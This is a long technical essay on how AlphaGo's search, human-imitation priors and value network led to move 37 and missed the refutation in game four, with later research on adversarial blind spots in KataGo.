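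In Seoul each player had two hours, followed by three periods of 60 seconds. Chen and colleagues tuned a time schedule that won 66.5% of games against the default of a fixed 30 seconds per move. The tuned schedule spent the most time around move 150, so move 37 would have received less than the maximum. At 50,000 simulations per second, AlphaGo would run 1.5 million simulations in 30 seconds, not counting any it ran during Lee's turns.

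The true number may be well above that. The version that played Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, spread across many machines. The distributed version that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 processors, which could in principle play over a million rollouts per second. But one master machine had to run the tree part of every simulation, which probably kept the actual rate well below that.

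At 50,000 simulations per second, a first visit to P10 after 19,000 simulations comes in less than half a second. On the exponent reading it takes about a hundredth of a second. On the sharpening reading it takes more than six minutes, which is far too long for one early move in a two-hour game, although a system running near the theoretical maximum speed could have made the visit in time. With the settings the paper most plausibly describes, a prior of one in ten thousand did little to keep AlphaGo from looking at P10. The search had time to try every legal point within the first second or so, so the prior is not a measure of how hard the move was to find.

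### What the search optimises

The PUCT rule came from engineering and not from a theorem about good play. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, later showed that it has a tidy interpretation. Let y(a) be the share of the simulations that goes to move a. As the search runs, the actual shares approach the ones that maximise

Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c · √N / (A + N).

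The first part is the average value of the moves, weighted by how often the search visits them. The second is a penalty for differing from the prior. A is the number of legal moves. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it is the sum over all moves of P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when the search visits each move in proportion to its prior. Statisticians call a penalty like this regularisation, hence the paper's title.

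The weight λ falls roughly as 5/√N, from about 0.05 after 10,000 simulations to 0.005 after a million. As simulations accumulate, the search goes from mostly following the prior to mostly following the values.

This form lets us calculate how much better a rare move has to be before AlphaGo plays it. The best shares are y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to one. For a favourite with a prior of 0.5 and a rare move with a prior of 0.0001 to get equal shares, the rare move's value has to be higher by almost exactly λ. After 10,000 simulations that is 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of winning chance. After a million it is 0.005, or a quarter of a percentage point. With a million simulations, then, a tiny advantage is enough as long as the estimate is steady, whereas *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reasons that the move must have had a very high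 value to overcome its low prior.

The rare move's own prior hardly affects this margin. A prior of one in a million would give nearly the same margin as one in ten thousand, because the KL penalty weights each move by its prior. The penalty comes almost entirely from taking visits away from the moves that people like, not from giving many visits to a move that they never play. A tiny prior delays the first few visits but makes hardly any difference after that.

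*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes this optimum differently, as the split of visits that makes the PUCT scores of all moves equal. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, which usually lowers that score, so the scores get closer together over time.

Grill and colleagues also prove that, if the values stay fixed, no move's actual share differs from its ideal share by more than (A − 1)/(A + N). With 325 legal moves and a million simulations, that limit is 0.03 percentage points, but with 50 simulations it is 86 points, which is too loose to be useful. In a real search the values also keep changing. A good move found late needs many more simulations before its visit count reflects its value, and the search may end first. AlphaGo searches longer when the most visited move and the highest-valued move disagree, which helps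 in this case. Grill and colleagues instead compute the ideal shares directly from the values and use those. Their modified AlphaZero did better than the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations.

### When the search fails to improve on the prior

With few simulations the search can do worse than the policy it started from. Danihelka and colleagues define an improvement as a choice whose expected value is at least that of a move drawn at random from the policy, and give a small counterexample. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A random draw from the policy is worth 0.2 on average, because it picks the winning move one time in five. A program that spends its two simulations on the two most probable moves finds that both are worth 0 and plays one of them, so it does worse than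 if it had drawn a move from the policy without searching.

Under the PUCT rule, a few more simulations solve the problem. The third simulation tries the first move again because no other move has a higher score. The fourth tries the winning move and returns a value of 1, and the search soon settles on that move. The situation at Move 37 is the same, except that there are 325 possible moves and the good one has a much smaller prior, so the search needs thousands of simulations instead of the four in the toy example.

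Danihelka and colleagues replace the fixed order with a random one. Their method draws a random number for each move from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior, and examines the n moves with the highest totals. Because the numbers come from this distribution, the move with the highest total is exactly a random draw from the policy. After evaluating the n moves, the program adds to each total a term that grows with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest result. That move is either the random draw itself or one at least as valuable, so if the values are correct, as the proof assumes, the program's choice is on average at least as good as a random draw from the policy.

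MuZero is a successor of AlphaZero that learns the rules of the game for itself. In experiments on a 9 by 9 board, it failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned even with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded MuZero.

The guarantee applies to the average over random draws, and a search with this guarantee would rarely have found move 37. Under the same made-up distribution as before, a random selection of 16 different moves includes a point with a prior of 0.0001 about 1% of the time. A search can therefore be guaranteed to improve on an imitation of human players and still almost never reach the good moves that humans neglect most. It needs either many simulations or a better prior to reach them.

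Danihelka and colleagues also question whether PUCT is the right rule for the first move in the tree. Its original form minimises the total loss over all tries, which suits a gambler who pays for every pull of a slot machine. In a search, examining a bad move only uses up time, and only the final choice counts. Danihelka and colleagues therefore use sequential halving. With 200 simulations, it might take 16 candidate moves, give each the same number of visits, drop the worse half, and repeat until one is left. Low-prior moves that make it into the selection get as many visits as the other candidates in the first round.

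AlphaGo had enough simulations for these problems to matter little at move 37, so whether it played the move depended on the evaluator. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves on its prior when the value estimates are accurate enough. If the evaluator overrates a bad rare move, the search is led to it just as it would be to a good rare move that the evaluator rates correctly. Among the about 300 points that the network rates low, the one that looks best at first is quite likely to be overrated. The search partly corrects for this by spending more simulations on moves that look good, which tests them against stronger replies, but it doesn't correct an error that persists in positions further down the tree.

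In chess, a network's value estimate can be right where its policy is wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that works like AlphaZero. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move showed up in the network's inner layers but the final policy output preferred another move, usually a quieter one. In 97.0% of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy preferred. In those puzzles, a search that tried both moves would initially favor the correct one after evaluating each once.

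## Which part of AlphaGo found the move

Some people cite move 37 to show that a search over an imitation of human players can find moves those players almost never choose, while others cite it in favour of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for winning. The person who started the LessWrong forum thread *what was so great about move 37* often used the move to imply that reinforcement learning has a "secret sauce" that imitation could never replicate. Dharna and colleagues count it among the cases suggesting that reward-driven algorithms can invent new knowledge.

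AlphaGo paired a search function with an evaluation function, a combination that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Its tree search looked ahead, guided by priors learned from human games, and averaged the evaluations of the positions it reached. Those evaluations came from rollouts and a value network trained on self-play. The phrase "search over a human prior" leaves out the evaluation function, which is a serious omission for move 37. The move, P10, had a lower prior than choosing a point at random would have given it, so only a high evaluation could have made it the most visited move.

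### What each part adds to playing strength

For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues built versions of AlphaGo with parts missing and had them play each other and the older Go programs at five seconds per move. The "simple predictor" in the table is the pattern-based one that AlphaGo normally uses until the deep network finishes computing.

| Source of the priors | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
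|---|---|---|---|
| Deep human-imitation network | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Deep human-imitation network | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Deep human-imitation network | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| Simple predictor | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Simple predictor | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Deep human-imitation network, no search | No | No | 1,517 |
| Simple predictor | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Removing the deep network trained to imitate human moves lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points, compared with 713 for removing the rollouts and 474 for removing the value network. The human-imitation network looks the most important of the three, and the value network, the only one that learned from self-play, looks the least important.

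The two networks' contributions don't add up neatly, though. The weakest version in the table uses the simple predictor and rollouts. Adding the deep policy network to it gains 959 points, and adding the value network instead gains 620. Adding both gains 1,433, which is less than the sum of the separate gains. The value network therefore adds 620 points if it is added first and 474 if it is added after the policy network, so there is no single correct figure for its contribution.

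The versions also divided their hardware differently. The full program ran its networks on eight graphics processors, two for the policy network and six for the value network. The version without the value network used all eight for the policy network, and the version without the deep policy network used all eight for the value network. The remaining network had more computing power in each case, so the ratings probably understate how much the missing network contributed.

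The ratings are less precise than they look. The policy network playing alone was rated 1,517, and the searching version with the simple predictor, value network and rollouts was rated 2,077. That gap implies that the searching version would win 96% of games between the two, but it won about 52%. The sample was small, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval was 67%.

The contribution of lookahead is the hardest to measure, because a search needs an evaluator to compare moves. The closest test is a separate set of games at two seconds per move, in which Silver and colleagues varied the number of search threads. The program's rating was 2,890 with forty threads and 2,203 with one. This drop of 687 points is about as large as the drop from removing the rollouts altogether. The tournament did not include a program that used the value network without a search, playing whichever move led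 to the position with the highest score. Such a program would have shown how much of AlphaGo's judgement did not depend on lookahead.

These ratings measure average strength over whole games, so a part can add hundreds of rating points by preventing ordinary mistakes and still make one unusual move harder to find. The deep human-imitation network was the most valuable part by this measure, but it worked against move 37 by giving P10 a low prior. With equal priors for all 325 empty points, the search would have tried P10 within its first few hundred simulations.

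The human-imitation network was a poor source for P10 itself, but it may still have helped the search evaluate the move. The search had to consider White's replies, Black's continuations, and so on for many moves, and at each position the network picked out the few moves worth examining. Without it, the search would have spread its simulations over bad replies, and its estimate of P10 would have been much less reliable.

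### Every version had some human prior

The versions without the policy network still used priors based on human play. The simple predictor works like the rollout policy, with some extra features, and the rollout policy learned from 8 million positions in human games on Tygem, another Go server. The tournament therefore compares a good imitation of human players with a crude one. Silver and colleagues report no version with equal priors for all moves, so their figures can't show how strong AlphaGo would have been with no human guidance.

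The simple predictor might have given P10 a much higher probability than the stronger one did. It uses the stones within two steps of the candidate move, the pattern around the opponent's last move, the distance to the last two moves, and a few tactical facts such as whether the move saves stones from capture. It does not use the distance from the edge, so it treats a shoulder hit on the fifth line the same as an ordinary one on the fourth if the nearby stones match. It also has a feature for moves that touch the opponent's last stone, even diagonally, as P10 touches Q11. People often answer next to the last stone, so this feature probably raises a move's probability.

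A version of AlphaGo that was 813 points weaker might therefore have started examining P10 sooner than the version that played it, because it imitated humans too crudely to reproduce their avoidance of the fifth line. It might still not have chosen the move, since it would have searched the replies less well.

### Human priors, self-play values

DeepMind kept the network trained to imitate humans for the priors, even though the copy improved by self-play was stronger on its own. Without search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program ranked at 2 amateur dan that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues presume that the weaker network worked better in the search because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network learned to find the single best one.

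Variety would matter because the PUCT rule makes the search slower to try moves with low priors. Suppose that in one position the human-imitation network gives three moves 40%, 25% and 10%, and the self-play network gives them 90%, 5% and 1%. If all three look equally good, the search first tries the third move after about five simulations with the human priors and after more than ninety with the self-play priors. This makes no difference at the top of the tree, which gets hundreds of thousands of simulations, but most positions get far fewer. With the self-play priors, a position that gets fifty simulations would never have its third move examined, and if that move is the refutation, the search scores the whole line wrongly.

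This explanation is sensible, but the paper does not test it. One test would be to flatten the self-play network's probabilities until they were as spread out as the human ones and see whether the difference disappeared. Another possible cause is that the self-play network, which learned only from games against its own earlier versions, stopped giving weight to good replies that those versions never played. The paper also gives no rating for the program with the self-play priors, so it isn't clear how much the choice mattered. AlphaGo Zero later did well with priors learned entirely from self-play, but its network learned to match how the search spread its visits over all the moves, which is a less one-sided target than the winner's move.

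Unlike the prior, the value network worked better in the search when it predicted the winner of games between copies of the self-play network than when it was based on the human-imitation network. A value network estimates who would win if both sides carried on playing like a particular policy. A weak policy will often let a doomed group of stones escape, so the estimate will overstate the group's chance of surviving. A stronger policy gives more accurate estimates. The prior can include weak moves as long as it also includes the good ones, but the value estimate needs to be accurate.

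For move 37, this means that self-play did not affect which moves the search tried first. The policy network trained by self-play might have given P10 a higher prior, because it had learned to win rather than to imitate, but the search did not use it. DeepMind has not published the probability that network gave the move. Self-play could influence the choice only through the value network, after the search had reached P10 based on its tiny prior.

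### How the value network came to judge unusual moves

DeepMind first trained the value network on human games from KGS, but it predicted the winners of new games poorly. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so the network memorised the results of the training games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones.

To fix this, Silver and colleagues generated 30 million new games and took just one position from each. The recipe for a game was:

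1. Pick a random number U between 1 and 450.
2. Let the human-imitation network play the first U − 1 moves for both sides, drawing each move at random from its probabilities.
3. Play move U completely at random, with every legal point equally likely.
4. Let the stronger self-play network play both sides to the end, and record who won.
5. Keep only the position right after the random move, together with the result.

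The network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new games, so it had mostly stopped memorising.

The random move was there to make the positions more varied. It also meant that every position used to train the published value network came directly after a move no player had chosen. Most of these moves were terrible, and the network learned how much they reduced the chance of winning. But a random choice is equally likely to fall on any point, including the good points that people neglect.

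About 2.7 million of the 30 million positions should have had their random move between move 20 and move 60. If each of those boards had one place for a fifth-line shoulder hit, the random move would have landed on it about 8,000 times. If the human-imitation network had chosen those moves instead, playing the shoulder hit one time in ten thousand, there would have been about 270 cases. By this rough estimate, the value network was trained on about thirty times as many examples of this sort of move as human-like play would have given it, each with the result of a game finished at strong amateur level.

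Human players lack this kind of evidence. If everyone learns that the fifth line is too high, nobody plays there or finds out on which boards the rule is wrong. A value network trained on thousands of such games can learn that Black does surprisingly well on some of those boards. The self-play network that finished the games was far weaker than Lee Sedol, but it made errors for both sides, and the average over many games can still be informative about a move that strong players had never tested.

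The position after move 37 closely resembled the positions used in this training. The first 36 moves came from a human player and a program with human priors, and P10 was a single departure from human habit, with White to reply. The network had trained on 30 million positions of that kind. A position reached after several strange moves in a row would have been less familiar, because the training method kept no positions from later in the game.

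The other half of the evaluator, the rollout policy, had no such training. It learned to imitate the Tygem players, but did so badly because it relied on small patterns. It could still improve during a game. When the search found a good reply in the tree, AlphaGo stored it with the surrounding pattern of stones, and the rollouts then played that reply with high probability wherever the pattern recurred. The rollouts therefore drew partly on human play and partly, in a rough way, on what the search had just found.

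On positions from human games, the value network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 such rollouts at every stage of the game. Yet the program without the value network was rated higher than the program without rollouts, and won 61% of the games between them. Silver and colleagues think the two methods complement each other, because the value network approximates the result of strong play, while rollouts score the end of the game exactly but reach it through weaker play.

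### The version that played Lee Sedol

All of this describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. In the Methods of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues explain how the Seoul version differed. It had larger networks, faster chips, and a new value network that learned from fast games AlphaGo played against itself instead of games between copies of a policy network. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, and Silver and colleagues call it an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero.

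The new training method had the whole program finish the games, searching before each move, instead of a network without lookahead. The whole program played better, so the results of its games were better evidence of who had been ahead. Each round of training also improved the next, because a better value network made AlphaGo stronger, and a stronger AlphaGo produced better games to learn from.

The description does not mention a random move. If DeepMind kept it, the argument about the 8,000 shoulder hits also applies to the version that played in Seoul, with more reliable game results. If DeepMind dropped it, unusual moves entered the training games only when AlphaGo's search chose them, and the value network would have seen far fewer fifth-line shoulder hits, though probably better ones.

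Either way, the new recipe makes it harder to divide the credit. The self-play games presumably also came from a search with human priors, since the paper describes the Seoul version as otherwise similar to the earlier one. When such a search found a good move that the priors had rated low, and the game went well, the value network was trained on the result. By March 2016, then, some of what the value network contributed came from lookahead done months before. The description "search over a human prior" fits the Seoul program better in one respect, because that search shaped its training as well as its play in the match, but worse in another, because it leaves out the judgement the value network had accumulated before the program played P10.

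The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul was rated almost 600 points above the one that beat Fan Hui, enough to win about 97% of games between them. DeepMind has not published how much of the gain came from the new value network and how much from the bigger networks, the new chips or the tuning. During development, the tuning gradually shifted weight from the rollouts to the value network, which suggests that the value network had become better than the rollouts at evaluating positions.

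### Silver's case for self-play

According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a report from Seoul during the match, Silver understood the move no better than the spectators did when it was played. After the game he went back to the control room and looked through AlphaGo's calculations, so he may be the programmer Redmond had heard about. He found the one-in-ten-thousand figure and explained that this probability of a human playing the move "guides the moves it considers". He said AlphaGo "discovered" the move "for itself", through a process of "introspection and analysis".

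The article takes this to mean that AlphaGo had learned the move's worth from millions of games against itself. Silver's words fit that reading, but "introspection and analysis" could just as well describe the search that AlphaGo ran during the game. The article also wrongly says that self-play rewarded the moves that won the most territory. Silver and colleagues based the reward only on whether the program won or lost, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. A program trained to collect territory would have had a reason to avoid P10, which offers White a large strip along the side.

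Silver explained more clearly, in the 2020 interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, that self-play keeps trying new things and the program adopts and builds on whatever works. Millions of these "micro discoveries" accumulate, so he found it unsurprising that the result includes ideas humans don't know.

His main example is the corner openings that AlphaGo Zero worked out for itself. The argument is persuasive there, because that program had no human games to learn from. Self-play had a more limited influence on AlphaGo's moves. The policy network that had tried new things and adopted what worked did not supply the priors, so its discoveries reached the published program only through the value network, which learned from the results of its finished games. Lee's stone at Q11 had also created a position that neither side had ever seen, so self-play can't have stored this particular move.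 It could supply general judgement about such positions, which the search then applied.

If the move came from self-play, it was also partly due to chance. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that two copies of AlphaGo, trained separately on the same human games, would not both have played it, because the training involves so many random choices. The paper is right that nothing guaranteed the move, but it doesn't follow that the move was a fluke of one training run. KataGo, which was trained separately, also favours the shoulder hit in AI Sensei's analysis, so many retrained AlphaGos would probably have favoured it too.

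### Judgement or lookahead

The best argument for crediting judgement over lookahead comes from KataGo's main developer, in a comment on *what was so great about move 37*. Since P10 leads to no critical tactics, the choice depends on the long-term value of the resulting shapes, and he doubts that anyone, bots included, could work that out by brute force. KataGo gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, so its choice is closer to a first instinct than to the result of a long calculation.

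In KataGo, as he describes it, the network proposes moves like this one and the search rejects those that fail tactically. AlphaGo's priors could not have contained the same kind of instinct, because they were learned from human games. If the move needed such an instinct, the instinct must have been in the evaluator, and mostly in the value network, since the rollouts played too poorly to capture anything subtle.

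This argument rests on what sort of move P10 is, and it has a gap. KataGo's network was trained on games that it played with a search, so it already holds the results of much earlier lookahead. KataGo now needs little search to find P10, but that is weak evidence of how much AlphaGo needed in 2016, with a weaker network. The rollouts may also have mattered more than their quality suggests. Enough games, even badly played ones, can show that stones facing the centre tend to end up useful.

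The records that would show which part of AlphaGo found move 37 probably existed on the evening of the game, but DeepMind released only the prior. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published the value network's score for each possible next position, each move's average value according to the value network alone and according to the rollouts alone, the priors, the share of simulations each move received, and the line of play the search expected. The same data for move 37 would show whether the value network ranked P10 first before any search, whether the rollouts agreed, and how the move's value changed as the search looked deeper.

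Fan Hui, Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li had access to AlphaGo's data for their commentary on the match, and Garlock reports that the commentary includes the program's assessments during the games. Each assessment is a single number that combines the value network, the rollouts and the search, so it can show that AlphaGo rated its position highly after P10, but not which part was responsible.

No one has published the direct experiment, which is to set up the position after move 36, run the Seoul program with one part removed at a time, and see which versions still play P10. Outsiders could run a similar test with KataGo by replacing its priors with those of HumanSL, the network that imitates human players, and keeping its own value estimates. If that program played P10, the result would confirm that a strong evaluator can overcome a human prior in this position. It would not show where AlphaGo's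 own evaluation came from, because KataGo's value estimates are much better than AlphaGo's were.

The evidence therefore shows that AlphaGo's evaluator and search led it to P10 despite the human prior, which made the move less likely. It does not show how much the value network, the rollouts and the lookahead that refined their scores each contributed. The value network is the most likely source, given the kind of move P10 was, the positions the network had trained on and the growing weight DeepMind gave it. A reasonable estimate of the chance that it was the source is 75%.

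## Move 78, the good move the search missed

Lee Sedol had already lost the match, three games to none, when game four began on 13 March 2016. He played White, and the first eleven moves repeated game two. He then used a strategy called amashi, taking territory along the edges and letting AlphaGo build a large area in the middle, which he planned to break into late. Lee had been trying this since game two without success. The strategy reminded Redmond of Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master, as Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*.

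Lee's strategy seemed about to fail again. His white stones in the centre had little room, and commentators were starting to expect him to lose. Lee then played move 78 at L11, directly between black stones at K11 and M11, a move called a wedge. Black can threaten to capture such a stone at once, but doing so takes moves that White can use to cut apart the black stones around it. AlphaGo replied at K10, and White's group in the centre eventually escaped.

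Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but had only come to "that realisation" around move 87. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports his clarification that he meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" on move 87. For eight moves, the program was losing its advantage while its estimate stayed high. From move 87 it played a run of moves that worsened its position, and it resigned after move 180.

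Google put the chance of a human playing Lee's wedge at one in ten thousand, the same as for move 37. The network trained to imitate human players had given almost no probability to the most celebrated human move of the match.

In June 2016 Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, gave a talk in Leiden with a slide on the mistake. According to a summary in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by wineandgolover, the slide listed two explanations, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, in which the answer lies deeper in the tree than the search can reach, and the other was a weakness in the value network, whose training set contained too few similar positions. Huang said that the latest version answered the wedge correctly. The forum user who summarised the talk understood that DeepMind had mostly trained it more.

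### Rare replies deeper in the tree

AlphaGo's search ran far fewer simulations on each of White's replies than on its own next move. Suppose it ran 1.5 million simulations on a turn and gave half of them to one move at every step. Ten moves down that line, about 1,500 would be left. Most positions in the tree are on lines the search visited less, so they get fewer.

At a position with 1,000 visits, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √1,000, or about 0.016. If the favourite reply has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0.05, it scores about 0.13, so the search never examines the unvisited move. At the top of the tree, the same move would get its first simulation within half a second.

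Two details complicate this for the wedge. First, if AlphaGo stored the flattened prior of 0.0021, the bonus at 1,000 visits would be 0.33, enough for the search to look at the move. Second, AlphaGo gave Black a 70% chance of winning, which means a value of about −0.4 for White. If unvisited moves count as 0, they all look better than White's known replies, and the search would have tried every empty point once, including L11, within a few hundred simulations.

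A single simulation of the wedge would probably not have helped. If the value network gave the resulting position −0.4 and the rollout was a loss for White, as it would be about 70% of the time, the simulation returned −0.7. The search would then not have tried the wedge again until the position before it had about 1.5 million visits, or about 4,400 with the flattened prior. Few positions inside the tree get that many. A rare reply can therefore get one noisy score and no further reading, so the search effectively misses it.

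But this explains only why AlphaGo's search might have missed the wedge before Lee played it. Once he had, the search started from the position with the wedge already on the board.

AlphaGo spent about a minute on move 79, its usual time, according to a chart that a user posted in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016). At 50,000 simulations per second, that is about three million simulations. Another user suggested that the unexpected move had hurt AlphaGo by leaving it with little earlier analysis to reuse. This is possible, but the user who posted the chart doubted that more time would have helped, since AlphaGo's evaluation did not drop for another eight moves.

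The depth is a better explanation. If each of the eight moves from 79 to 86 had received half the simulations at its position, about 12,000 of the three million would have reached the position before move 87. If AlphaGo's search had instead given each of Lee's four moves in that stretch 10%, only about 19 would have reached it, fewer than the 40 visits AlphaGo needed before it added a position to the tree. Four moderately unexpected replies in a row, each far more likely than one in ten thousand, would therefore have been enough to keep that position out of the tree.

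This also shows how Huang's two explanations fit together. A search can make up for a poor value network if it reads far enough to reach positions that the network and the rollouts judge correctly, but here those positions were too far away.

### Whether the wedge worked

On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant", and Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Redmond then went through the game carefully, including with members of the DeepMind team, and by the next day he was convinced that the move "didn't actually work", Garlock writes.

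The suspected refutation is a black stone at L10, which threatens to capture the wedge from below. Among the professionals whose opinions the forum thread collected, Kim Myungwan (9 dan) found no line that worked for White after L10 in his live commentary, and Zhang Dongyue (5 dan) found none afterwards. An Younggil (8 dan) posted the line he considered strongest for Black, and Cho Hyeyeon (9 dan) wrote that the wedge did not work. In one dissenting analysis, White gives up on the centre, reduces Black's area at the top by about 10 points and gains about 15 on the right, which would have kept the game close.

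L10 was not easy to find under pressure. An said he had not seen it while watching the game. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, found that neither Gu Li nor Ke Jie, the top Chinese player, had gone over L10 when discussing the wedge on their streams.

The wedge very probably fails against the best reply. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo still gives Black a comfortable lead after it. Lee said at the press conference that he had found no other move and that the praise puzzled him. When he retired in 2019, he attributed the win to a "bug" in the program's response to his "tricky" play, according to The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019).

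If so, overlooking the wedge before Lee played it did AlphaGo no harm, because the move doesn't work. The serious error was answering at K10 instead of L10. The human-imitation network probably gave L10 a respectable prior, since threatening to capture a stone that has just landed between two of yours is about the first thing a beginner would think of. The search almost certainly examined L10 and preferred K10 because the evaluator misjudged what followed.

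In game four, then, the search had plenty of time but chose the wrong move, mainly because its evaluator was wrong for too many moves in a row. The game is a poor example of a low prior hiding a good move, although low priors may have contributed deeper in the tree if some of White's strongest follow-ups were also moves that people rarely play. DeepMind has not published those priors.

Solomon thought it unfair to call the wedge a bluff, since it was also Lee's best chance. If every move loses against perfect play, the sensible choice is the one most likely to induce a mistake. AlphaGo's search could not easily have found such a move, because it assumed the opponent would evaluate positions as AlphaGo did. Against that opponent, a move that exploits a blind spot in AlphaGo's evaluations looks no better than any other losing move.

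### The moves people remember

During the match, Hassabis tweeted that move 78 and move 37 would be discussed "for a very long time". Each move was played by the winner of its game, so the two are a selected sample. AlphaGo played 517 moves in the five games, and move 37 is the only one whose prior became famous.

Some of AlphaGo's other moves were strange and bad. From move 87 to move 101 of game four, it made eight moves that baffled observers. According to *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016), commentators wondered during the game whether its odd moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. They had seen odd moves work all week and could not tell the difference by looking.

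These moves probably had low priors too, since strong amateurs would not have played them. A program of this kind tries the most low-prior moves when it is losing, and the rule that helps it find good moves among them also leads it to consider terrible ones. Some low-prior moves are threats that any competent opponent would answer, but in some rollouts the opponent fails to answer and the threat succeeds, so the move's average score is too high. Threats also delay the bad outcome by a few moves, sometimes beyond the depth the search reaches.

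A case in game five is harder to classify. After a fight in the lower right, many commentators saw a severe continuation for AlphaGo, playing White. AlphaGo instead made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed its own group. In *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the game, Fan Hui calls the choice foolish from the point of view of someone seeking the best move, but he found in the program's data that its estimated chance of winning had hardly changed. The dead stones later helped White at the bottom of the board, and by move 68 the estimate was above 70%.

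AlphaGo won that game, so people who remember the exchange at all think of it as an odd sacrifice. If AlphaGo had lost, people would list the same two moves with its blunders from game four. The result also partly determines how people judge Lee's moves. Solomon compared the wedge to Lee's move 125 in game three, which also aimed to provoke an error. AlphaGo answered move 125 well, and few people talk about that move.

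A fair test would use KataGo HumanSL to estimate how likely a top professional was to play each of AlphaGo's 517 moves. For the moves below, say, 0.1%, an ordinary KataGo network would then measure how many points each gained or lost. The game records are public, so anyone could do this. It would show how often AlphaGo's departures from human play were improvements, which can't be judged from one brilliant move. The departures would probably be mostly fine while AlphaGo was ahead or level, and bad after move 87 of game four.

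### Blind spots in stronger programs

An audience member in Leiden asked Huang how many more weaknesses like the one in game four AlphaGo had. DeepMind's programmers had said they were not good enough at Go to test its weaknesses themselves. Later work on KataGo gives some idea of the answer. It also shows that the problem is not limited to programs that start from human games, because KataGo learned mainly from self-play.

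Many consider problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection of Go problems from 1713, the hardest ever composed. Huge groups race to capture each other, and early choices have effects that appear as much as 100 moves later. Jane Street, the trading firm whose blog covered KataGo's development, reports that earlier programs, including the strongest KataGo network of the time, almost completely failed to understand the problem. They missed key moves because the shapes were so unusual.

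KataGo's developer then trained that network on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from variations on it, and the rest were ordinary games. The training didn't indicate which moves humans thought best, but most of the starting positions came from human solutions, which helped guide the search. KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. In the end it suggested three new moves and estimated that White wins by one or two points, whereas Black wins by three in the best human line.

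Even after this training, KataGo needed tens of thousands of simulations in some lines before it settled on what seemed to be the right move. The training made the bigger difference. Ordinary self-play rarely produces positions like these, so before this training the network had not learned to handle them, and its priors and values were both unreliable.

The problem was composed to be difficult, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo could also lose whole games to an opponent that amateurs beat easily. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger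 ones with more search.

The first adversary exploited a quirk in how KataGo ended games, and a simple added rule stopped it completely. The second, more serious adversary used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It won by steering the game towards a kind of position in which KataGo misjudges whether one of its large groups is safe. KataGo typically put its winning chance above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the group. AlphaGo's estimate fell similarly in game four, from a less extreme starting point. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS more than 90% of the time.

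KataGo's developer then started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: more of this training, nine alternating rounds of training an adversary and a defender, and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer. New adversaries beat all three. The table shows results at different amounts of search by the victim, with a newly trained or retrained adversary for each defended version.

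| Victim | Victim's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with special training | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, with special training | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
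| KataGo, May 2024, with more special training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
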